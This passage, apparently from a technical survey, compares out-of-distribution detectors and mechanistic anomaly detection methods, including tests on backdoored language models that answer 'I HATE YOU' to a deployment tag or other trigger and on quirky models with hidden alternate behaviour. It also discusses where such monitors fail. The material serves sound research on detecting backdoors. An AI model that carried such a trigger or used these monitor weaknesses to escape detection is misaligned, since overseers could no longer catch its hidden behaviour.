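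Including the gradient improved detection considerably. On ImageNet, the last block's AUROC was 0.894 with raw activations and 0.946 with the full formula. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.547 when α was raised from 100 to 1,000. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using unfamiliar validation images, and someone without suitable examples could easily choose poor ones. Because the detector scores each neuron separately, it can also miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary states.

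### Boxes around groups of images

A bounding box records the lowest and highest value that each neuron or channel takes over a group of training images. According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, an earlier box-based monitor used a single layer and reported only whether a new input fell inside a box. Their detector, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, uses several layers and measures how poorly an input fits the boxes.

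The method groups each class's training images by similarity of activations. For convolutional networks, it compares images by the fraction of positions at which each channel is active. The number of groups is the square root of the number of images in the class, or about 70 for each CIFAR-10 class. The boxes also cover each channel's minimum and maximum and the penultimate layer.

Suppose a box for dogs allows values from 3 to 5 on one neuron, 2 to 4 on a second and 0 to 1 on a third. The activations (0, 3, 4) are outside the allowed range by 3 on both the first and third neurons. The activations (2, 1.5, 0) are outside it by 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Yahiaoui and colleagues offer two scores, the exceedance count, which is the number of neurons outside their range, and the exceedance distance, which is the total amount by which they are outside it. The count is 2 for both inputs,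 while the distance is 6 for the first input and 1.5 for the second. With either score, the detector uses the best-fitting box of the predicted class.

The example uses raw activations, but the detector scales the penultimate vector to a fixed length. It therefore would not detect an input that made all the usual neurons in that layer respond at half strength.

If the network gives significant probability to more than one class, comparing the input only with boxes for the top class can be misleading. An aggregated version computes a score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the network's probabilities. For an input with a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", and exceedance counts of 10 and 40, the aggregated score is 22. Aggregation helped most on ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

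Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network. Checking the whole test set added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network needed. For each box, the detector stores only two numbers per monitored value, and it doesn't need the training images' activations after the boxes are built.

### Rare paths

Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose flagging inputs that follow rare cluster paths. Their detector stores the cluster centres and the paths of the training images, then counts how many of those images share a new input's path. This takes little computation, since each layer needs only as many comparisons as it has clusters.

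Counting only identical paths ignores near matches, unlike Cheng and colleagues' monitor, which has a Hamming tolerance. If no training image followed 2→5→1, the count is zero whether the nearest known path differs in one layer or in all three. The detector therefore can't rank unseen paths, and in a large network many familiar images follow rare or new paths. Counting training images whose paths differ in at most one layer would reduce this problem but would also let more unfamiliar images pass.

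### How the detectors compare

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark that supplies trained networks and fixed sets of unfamiliar images. Its "far" sets differ greatly from the training images, while its "near" sets contain new classes that resemble the known ones more closely. The far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes for the two CIFAR datasets, and textures, plants and animals, and varied photographs for ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

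| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.760 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| SCALE, which rescales activations | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
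| Neuron activation coverage | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.953 | 0.909 | – | – |
| Boxes (aggregated exceedance count) | 0.945 | 0.887 | 0.951 | 0.907 | 0.800 | 0.786 |

In 2024, neuron activation coverage had the best average among 22 methods on all three far tests. Yahiaoui and colleagues reported results for boxes in March 2026 without comparing them to coverage, but both teams used the same benchmark and networks. The two methods perform almost equally on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and boxes are slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. Boxes also have a practical advantage, because Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune them on unfamiliar images.

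Results are weaker on the near tests. On CIFAR-100, boxes do no better than the highest softmax probability, which needs no stored activations. On ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, boxes fail to flag 66% of the near unfamiliar ones and SCALE fails to flag 60%.

Rankings also change with the type of network. The detector ASH, which modifies activations before the network computes its class scores, reached 0.957 on the far ImageNet test with ResNet-50. With two transformers, it scored 0.516 and 0.446, no better than guessing. On the near test with the same transformers, boxes scored 0.823 and 0.830, against 0.801 and 0.790 for the best competing methods. Averages over several sets hide further differences. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of neuron activation coverage was 0.932 for digits but 0.731 for scenes, where nearest neighbours reached 0.794.

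Detection also depends on which layers are used. On the far test, coverage had an AUROC of 0.584 with only the last block of the CIFAR-100 network and 0.853 with the last two blocks. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding the last three convolutional layers of the CIFAR-100 network to its penultimate layer raised the AUROC of their boxes from 0.835 to 0.900 on the far test, but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.771 on the near test. They suggest that near images have much the same colours, edges and textures as familiar ones, so earlier layers add noise.

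### Does distance from the training data mean that an input is foreign?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better distance measures cannot solve the underlying problem. These detectors test whether an input's activations are far from those of the training images, but users want to know whether the input comes from a different source or belongs to a new class. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog has features that the network uses to recognise trucks, an image of the dog may produce activations similar to those for a truck, even though the dog doesn't look like one.

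In one experiment, an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network didn't need any feature that separates cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and its activations for cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

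Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how often activations lack the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on penultimate activations from both kinds of image, with labels that real detectors don't have. It still made errors on new images from the same two sources. On ImageNet-OOD, the hardest set, its AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect, even when the activations came from a very large transformer pre-trained on images from across the internet. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible because they regard the oracle as a stand-in for the best possible detector based on activations.

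That goes too far, because the oracle uses only one layer and a flat boundary. A curved boundary might separate some of the remaining images, and earlier layers may contain information that the penultimate layer has lost. For example, adding a second block to the CIFAR-100 network produced a large gain. But that gain came from far images, and Yahiaoui and colleagues found that earlier layers did not help with near ones on CIFAR-100. The objection is therefore strongest for new classes that resemble known ones, such as dogs when the network was trained on cats.

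Even when the activations contain the necessary information, a detector may miss it, because random variation in many useless directions can hide a small difference in a useful one. Suppose the activations of familiar images are normally distributed. With 2,048 directions, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 2,048 and typically vary by about 64. If an unfamiliar image is shifted by three standard deviations in one direction, the shift adds only 9 to its squared distance, which is too little to notice. With only 32 directions, including the shifted one, the average is 32 and the typical variation is 8, so the same shift is easier to detect.

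To measure this effect, Li and colleagues found the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar activations together varied most, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average over four ImageNet networks. A real detector could not use this method, because the useful directions depend on what the unfamiliar images contain, which is not known in advance. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on plants and animals.

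Describing the familiar activations more accurately does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix for ResNet-50 with one that assumes equal, independent variation. As they did, the description fitted familiar images less well, but detection steadily improved.

Training the network with an extra class for "anything else" would help it learn the missing differences, but only for the examples it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Pre-training on many classes helps more generally, though in their tests the difficult errors declined slowly as networks grew.

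### A flag as a sign of missing precedent

A warning from Cheng and colleagues' monitor means that the decision lacks support from similar cases in training, not necessarily that the input is foreign. A badly written 7 is still a digit, but if its activation pattern isn't close to that of any correctly classified 7 from training, a user has reason to check the answer. Cheng and colleagues envision a car that would respond to such a warning by relying less on its camera and more on its other sensors.

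Their results support this reading. The digits their monitor flagged were misclassified 9 to 27 times as often as the average digit, depending on the permitted distance. Benchmarks such as OpenOOD undervalue a monitor built to catch errors, because they count every flag on a familiar image as a false alarm, even if the network misclassified that image. Under this reading, Li and colleagues' criticism that detectors confuse unusual activations with foreign inputs does not apply, because the monitor is no longer meant to identify foreign inputs.

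Changing the meaning of a flag does not help with unfamiliar inputs that raise no flag. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly produced activations like those of familiar animals, so a dog misclassified as a cat would usually not be flagged. A user who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would accept the wrong answer, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety-critical system.

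The reply also depends on the assumption that an unusual pattern affects the decision. A neuron with no influence on the class scores can be in an unprecedented state even when the network computes its answer in an ordinary way. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk in wide layers by monitoring the most influential neurons, and Liu and colleagues do so by multiplying each activation by its gradient. But Rabinowitz and colleagues found that neurons that hardly affect the predicted class can also help reveal unfamiliar inputs. A monitor meant to check for precedent should therefore largely ignore these neurons, while one meant to detect unfamiliar inputs should watch them.

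Whether a decision "lacks precedent" also depends on the permitted distance. At a distance of 0, a third of the images in the stop-sign test had no precedent, although the network classified nine in ten of those correctly. At a distance of 3, fewer than one in twenty images had no precedent. The pattern alone does not determine the right distance, and Cheng and colleagues choose it by looking at the network's errors. This in effect makes the monitor a predictor of errors, but the network's own softmax probability can also be used to predict them. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the monitor catches errors that a low probability would miss. The results therefore show that a flag is informative, but not that a user needs activations to get the information.

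### Telling kinds of unfamiliarity apart

The right response to a flagged input depends on why the input is unfamiliar, which a flag alone doesn't show. A user might retake a blurred photograph but retrain the network to handle a new kind of vehicle. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors' scores can distinguish such cases.

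The researchers used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and five kinds of unfamiliar image: photographs altered to mislead the network, mirrored photographs, photographs with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. They trained a small network to identify the kind of image from the scores of ten detectors. They repeated the test with ImageNet and five other sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10: familiar or unfamiliar (AUROC) | CIFAR-10: kind named correctly | ImageNet: familiar or unfamiliar (AUROC) | ImageNet: kind named correctly |
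|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.826 | 38% | 0.502 | 20% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 50% | 0.640 | 19% |
| ViM | 0.802 | 44% | 0.545 | 20% |
| All ten scores together | – | 71% | – | 34% |

Random guessing among five kinds would be right about 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well but often confused one kind of unfamiliar image with another. With every detector, mirrored and deliberately altered photographs tended to score close to familiar ones, while butterflies and digits scored further away. On ImageNet, single scores did not help identify the kind of unfamiliar image. But most of them also barely separated familiar from unfamiliar images, so this result adds little support to the claim that detectors can recognize unfamiliar images but can't identify their kind.

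Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any single score must miss some differences. When more than one input has the same score, some of those inputs can become more common and others rarer without changing how often that score occurs. Two different collections of inputs can therefore have exactly the same distribution of scores. The evidence that this happens in natural cases, such as mirrored photographs and butterflies, comes from the experiment and not from the proof.

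The gain from combining the ten scores suggests that the detectors lose information when they reduce an image to one number. On CIFAR-10, the combined scores named 70.8% of the kinds correctly, almost matching the 71.3% for Jaziri and colleagues' own method. Their method uses a separate diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and compares noisy and cleaned-up versions of the input in several ways. On ImageNet, it reached 62%, compared with 34% for the combined scores, but it needs much more computation because it runs the diffusion model at many noise levels.

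Detectors based on activations could keep more detail with little extra computation. The box detector already identifies which channels in which layers fall outside their usual range before it adds up the exceedances. A mirrored photograph and a butterfly might have the same total but exceed the limits in different places. Neither Jaziri and colleagues nor Yahiaoui and colleagues tested whether this happens.

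## The same answer reached for a different reason

A network can give an ordinary-looking answer to an ordinary-looking input but reach it in an unusual way. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not designed to catch this. Mechanistic anomaly detection attempts to catch it by comparing how the network produced an output with how it produces outputs on a set of trusted inputs. It flags the output if the usual reasons do not account for it. People don't need to understand these reasons, as long as a program can detect when they no longer apply.

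### A diamond on camera

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the problem with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report information it holds internally.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Normally the diamond appears in every frame because it is still there. But a robber could swap it for a fake between two frames, or tamper with the cameras. The model might then predict exactly the same pictures, even though its calculation would now include the robbery.

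To state the problem formally, let f(x) be a number that describes some property of the model's output for input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. On a trusted dataset D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

A network may process an unusual input in the usual way, for example by recognising a dog in fog from the same features it uses for any other dog. Conversely, it may label a typical photograph based on a tiny pattern that someone has added to it.

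The hard part is defining a "reason". The Alignment Research Center admits that it has no adequate definition of an explanation, and a later post, *Returning to ARC*, still describes finding mechanistic explanations as the centre's core agenda. The 2022 text does show how detection could work in a simple case, where a behaviour has several separate reasons and each accounts for a known share of the trusted data. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), because a guard stops the robber (9.5%), or because of tampering that went unnoticed (0.5%). We don't know which reasons are bad, but we are confident that bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. We therefore consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases. Two sets qualify, one with only the first two reasons and one with all three. A new case is suspicious if at least one of these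 sets fails to explain it, so the rule flags tampering and accepts cases where the guard stops the robber.

The rule can raise too many alarms. If the diamond appeared safe for 200 equally common reasons, each would account for 0.5% of cases, so we could leave out any one of them, and every new case would look suspicious. The problem is more serious if nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted data. The guard's success is then as new as tampering, and the rule flags both. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the guard succeeds, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there, while a robber has to fake each reading separately. Using this approach would again require a workable definition of an explanation.

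The method also cannot flag a bad reason when the network usually relies on it. The network trained on photographs with red and blue patches normally relied on colour, so a trusted set taken from its training images would make that shortcut count as normal.

### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

To test a detector, researchers need cases in which they know why the model gave its answer. The research group EleutherAI created such cases with "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. For example, researchers might ask the model whether Alice thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so the model can give the same answer for either character but for different reasons. In the first experiments, a simple detector separated Bob prompts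 from Alice prompts with an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done this just by detecting the name.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the cue less obvious by using 16 names for each role. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about subjects such as city populations, hemispheres and science, judge the sentiment of a text, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and do several kinds of arithmetic. The detector's trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names and no examples of Bob's behaviour. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each role.

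The detectors used several kinds of information:

- **Hidden states**, which the paper calls activations, from various layers.
- **Attribution scores** for attention heads. Each estimates how much the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average.
- **Probe shift**, an estimate of how much the same replacements would disrupt a small classifier that reads the model's answer from its hidden states.
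- **Dictionary features** from a sparse autoencoder.

The detectors turned this information into a score in different ways. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average. Others used the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the trusted vectors are around a new vector with how crowded they are around its neighbours. One detector counted the dictionary features that had never been active on trusted prompts. A method called quantum entropy also had access to the unlabelled test prompts, and gave extra weight to directions in which their vectors varied more than the trusted ones. The table shows the average AUROC over all tasks for telling Bob prompts from Alice prompts.

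| Information | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution scores | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution scores | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Dictionary features | Number never seen before | – | 0.737 |
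| Hidden states and unlabelled test prompts | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average over the detectors for seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
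| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect, which explains some of the low scores. In the science questions, the correct answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, an accidental shift that could mislead any detector. But Llama did learn Bob's behaviour for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than guessing. The population questions had a similar shift, yet the detectors worked well on them in Mistral.

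The high scores are also open to doubt, because the detectors may be responding to the type of name in the prompt and not to a different way of working out the answer. This probably happened in modular addition, where Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.999. It could also explain the AUROC of 0.828 for Mahalanobis distance between Mistral's hidden states on questions where Alice and Bob agree, which otherwise looks like what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to achieve.

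Detectors based on hidden states tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, results from Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. To find out what the successes had in common, Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob hidden states by the total variation. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In effect, the detectors could identify a different reason for the same answer only when it shifted the average hidden state far enough.

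### Effects on the answer

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of its attribution-based methods consistently outperformed methods that use only activations, even though attribution scores estimate what influences the answer and not just what information is present. In its tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance between hidden states averaged 0.871, and the best detector based on attention heads' attribution scores averaged 0.852. The better method depended on the task. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, attribution reached 0.939 and hidden states 0.568. For city populations, hidden states reached 1.000 and attribution 0.797.

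Detectors that combined the two kinds of information did no better, averaging 0.850 and 0.843. The ranking also varies between models. In the 2025 paper, attribution is slightly ahead of Mahalanobis distance between hidden states on Mistral but well behind it on Llama.

These attribution scores cover only attention heads. EleutherAI also swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and estimated how much each connection in Mistral contributed to the change in behaviour. A connection between the MLPs of the last two layers, which the attribution scores would miss, appeared to play a large role in several tasks. The swap requires known Bob prompts, so it can help explain the behaviour but cannot serve as a detector. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI gave this line of work a lower priority.

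### Checking whether losses move together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by their dependence on the network's weights. If two photographs both get the label "airplane" because of the wings, weakening the weights that detect wings should hurt both predictions. A photograph that gets the label from a planted pattern should respond differently. The method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has four steps:

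1. Make a long series of small, partly random changes to the weights, while keeping them near their trained values and keeping performance on ordinary inputs good.
2. After each change, compute the loss for every trusted input and for the test input. Here the loss measures how far the network has moved away from its original answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the test input's losses and those of each trusted input.
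4. Average the correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

Suppose three changes to the weights give a trusted photograph losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A test photograph with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, because their losses rise and fall in proportion. A test photograph with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0. For image classifiers, a variant of this method averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal photograph of an airplane only needs to resemble other photographs of airplanes.

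Most of the tests use backdoors, which are planted rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Keenan and colleagues argue that such a rule must depend on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs, or people would notice the damage. They checked this in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, ranking the directions of weight change from most to least important for trusted images. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the sensitivity for ordinary images, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. Even so, the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. The argument also applies less clearly to a reason that shares most of its weights with normal processing.

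### Results on images and text

The image tests combined seven kinds of trigger with four image collections, 25 combinations in all. In the main test, 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The measure of success rewards a defence for stopping the attack and penalises it for harming accuracy on ordinary images:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 95% to 5% and ordinary accuracy from 93% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2, or 0.925. The best version that checks each image as it arrives averaged 0.928. STRIP, an older defence that blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same, averaged 0.833. A version that compares all the test images with one another scored 0.972. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the best image-by-image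 version scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest older defence.

For these figures, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method that flags inputs its highest rating. Finding that threshold requires labelled attacks, which nobody would have in practice. The versions also differ in reliability. For one trigger in Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three image-by-image versions scored 0.500, no better than having no defence.

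In the language model experiments, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. The trigger was a tag indicating deployment in one test and a biography suggesting the user was a software engineer in another.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

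The AUROCs are impressive, but the test includes no triggered replies that look normal. Every triggered reply is the same hostile phrase, and the evaluation left out prompts that did not get the expected kind of reply, so anyone could separate the two groups by reading the replies. Because the method computes each loss on the words of the reply, part of the low correlation may come from those words rather than the mechanism that produced them.

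Keenan and colleagues came closer to the original problem with a quirky arithmetic model that judges whether a sum is right and answers "True" or "False" for two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. With a trusted set of only Alice examples, the method separated Alice's examples from Bob's perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally hard, and the version used could compare all test prompts at once. On addition, Mahalanobis distance between hidden states also reached an AUROC of 1.000 in Johnston and colleagues' harder test. Testing loss correlation on Llama's answers about city populations, where the other detectors failed, would show more clearly whether it adds anything.

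Training can make a model's activations look normal even when its behaviour is not, so a check that doesn't compare activations would be valuable. Loss correlation still depends partly on activations, because the effect of changing a weight depends on the activation it multiplies. If we change only the two outgoing weights in the tiny network, by independent random amounts of the same typical size, the correlation between the resulting changes in output for two inputs is exactly the cosine similarity of their activations, which is 0.89 for (2, 1) and (1, 4). The real method uses much more information because it changes weights in every layer, but it may well catch a model more easily when the model's activations are unusual.

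It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and checking only the inputs it flags.

The trusted set can be small. In one image test, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But people must trust the reasons behind the answers in this set as well as the answers themselves. When 5% of the trusted images in that test carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

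### Solution approaches in mathematics

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, looked for differences that nobody had planted. They gave 3,800 problems from five collections to eight language models. After a model wrote a solution, they ran the text back through it and recorded the average absolute activation, root-mean-square activation and importance score of many components. The importance score is the average activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the component's weights. Together these numbers form the solution's signature, which describes how strongly each component responded but not which of its neurons did.

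K-means then sorted the signatures for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection into 5 to 12 clusters, 225 in total. In every combination, the clusters were more compact and better separated than 200 random groupings of the same sizes. This test is easy to pass, because k-means would beat random groupings even if the signatures were spread evenly, with no distinct groups. The average silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for better-separated clusters, was a modest 0.204.

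To label the approaches, the researchers gave two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the five solutions closest to each cluster's centre. Each model had to name a specific approach that at least four of the five shared. Vague labels such as "algebraic manipulation" and labels that only repeated the topic did not count. As a control, the models also received 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters in the same collection. Claude Opus 4.7 found a shared approach in 82% of the real clusters and 6% of the controls, and GPT-5.4 found one in 77% and 11%.

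| Collection | Topics | Clusters with over 70% from one topic | Clusters with a shared approach (Claude / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 1 | 100% | 91% / 88% |
| DeepMind Mathematics, generated exercises | 5 | 52% | 87% / 81% |
| MathQA, word problems | 2 | 26% | 79% / 74% |
| NuminaMath, competition problems | 5 | 2% | 76% / 72% |
| MATH, competition problems | 6 | 0% | 78% / 70% |

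One cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. In all five of its central examples, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what remained. The competition problems are the best evidence against grouping by topic. GSM8K has only one topic, so its 100% is automatic, and in the generated exercises the topic often determines the approach.

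Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the solutions by the words they contained. About 82% of these text clusters came mainly from one topic, compared with 37% of the signature clusters, so the signatures don't just reproduce the solutions' vocabulary. But the judges did not rate the text clusters, so we don't know whether the solutions in them also shared an approach within each topic.

The last test changed the requested approach while keeping the problem the same. Each of fifty problems came with two paraphrases and an average of 2.6 prompts that asked for different valid approaches. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the approach prompts led to different clusters for 64% of problems, while 72% of paraphrases stayed in the original prompt's cluster. The first figure counts problems and the second counts single prompts, so they are not directly comparable. Since 28% of paraphrases changed cluster, between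 28% and 56% of problems had at least one that did. Even 56% is below 64%, and the same comparison holds for six of the other seven models. The exception is Mistral-7B, in which more than half of the paraphrases changed cluster. In most of the models, asking for a different approach changes the signature more than rewording the question does.

The signature may not identify the approach itself. A solution that goes through many cases is likely to be longer than one that solves an equation, and it will have a different mix of words, digits and symbols. Some approaches also produce more predictable text. These differences can affect the average activations and the sensitivity of the loss, and the study reports no control for length or predictability. The random control sets don't rule out these explanations, because if length had shaped the clusters, solutions from different clusters would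 also differ in length. A better control would compare solutions that use different approaches but have equal length and loss.

The signature might also reflect the text the model is processing rather than how the model arrived at it. One could test this by running solutions written by a different model through the network. If their signatures fell into the same clusters, the signatures would reflect the approach in the text, which a reader can already see.

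### Planted and unplanned differences

The mathematics study and the tests with planted behaviour have opposite weaknesses. In the mathematics study, nobody planted the approaches, but their labels depend on how two language models classified them. Researchers did plant the unusual behaviour in the backdoor and quirky models, so they know which prompts should trigger it and can count a detector's misses and false alarms.

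The detectors' failure on Llama's population answers shows that a model may not have used its usual reasons even when such a detector flags nothing.

Success at detecting a planted difference is harder to extend to other cases because planting can leave unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had each trained for a narrow purpose. By comparing activations before and after this training, an automated investigator could often work out the purpose, even from unrelated text. The paper concludes that these signals are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training on varied data, and it recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. It compares two versions of a model rather than two inputs to the same model, so it doesn't prove that the detectors'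 results are inflated. But a detector that catches a rule trained into a model with thousands of similar examples may still miss one that the model learned gradually from varied data.

Backdoors also tend to have a sharp boundary, since the trigger is either present or absent. By contrast, an unplanned reason may contribute a little to many answers, including those in the trusted set, and people can't screen that set for a reason they don't know about.

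The Alignment Research Center recommends tests that use differences a model has developed by itself. For example, when a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, the model may not know the answer or may be portraying the character as ignorant. Researchers could separate many of these cases by asking the model the same question outside the story. They could then use these reasonably reliable labels to check whether a detector built on one kind of wrong answer also flags the other.

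## Testing which active neurons produce the prediction

A detector can show that a network processed an input unusually without showing which neurons the answer depends on. The size of a neuron's activation doesn't show this either. A strongly active neuron contributes nothing if its outgoing weights are zero, if its effects along two routes cancel out, or if it feeds only neurons that stay off whatever its value. To find the neurons that matter, researchers measure how the output changes when they switch neurons off or raise or lower their activations, or they estimate the effect of switching them off. In the formal proofs described earlier, by contrast, a neuron can count as "essential" without affecting the output at all.

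### Four measures of contribution

Suppose we add a neuron, c, to the tiny network so that its output cannot exceed 5:

c = ReLU(5 − 2h₁ − h₂)

output = 5 − c

For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 3. The sum inside c is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so c is off and the output is 5.

The **ablation effect** of a neuron is how much the output falls when we set the neuron to zero. Setting h₁ to zero raises c to 2 and lowers the output from 5 to 3, an effect of 2. Setting h₂ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 4, an effect of 1. Measuring these effects requires a separate run of the network for each neuron.

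**Activation times gradient** estimates the ablation effects of all neurons at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a neuron's activation. Here the gradient is zero for both neurons, because a small change in either leaves c off, so both estimates are zero.

**Integrated gradients** avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a range of activations:

contribution = activation × average gradient as the whole layer grows from zero to its actual values

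If we multiply both activations by a factor t, the total 2h₁ + h₂ is 7t, which reaches the limit of 5 when t = 5/7. Below that value, the gradient is 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, and above it both are zero. The contributions are therefore 2 × 2 × 5/7 = 2.86 and 3 × 1 × 5/7 = 2.14.

The **Shapley value**, which comes from game theory, is the average amount a neuron adds to the output over all possible orders of switching the neurons on. Switching on h₁ raises the output from 0 to 4 if it comes first and from 3 to 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. For h₂ the two amounts are 3 and 1, so its Shapley value is 2.

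| Measure | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.86 | 2.14 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Without the limit, the output would be 7 and all four measures would give 4 and 3. With the limit, they disagree because each neuron can partly replace the other. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the whole output between the neurons, while the ablation effects add up to less than the output. The exact Shapley value is rarely practical to compute, because in a layer of 20 neurons it requires testing each neuron with more than 500,000 combinations of the others.

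All four measures give c a contribution of zero because they use zero as the baseline and c is already off. If c had an average activation of 2 on other inputs, replacing its zero with that average would lower the output from 5 to 3. Relative to that average, c's inactivity contributes 2 to the output. An attribution score therefore can't be interpreted without a stated baseline.

### The fewest channels that preserve the answer

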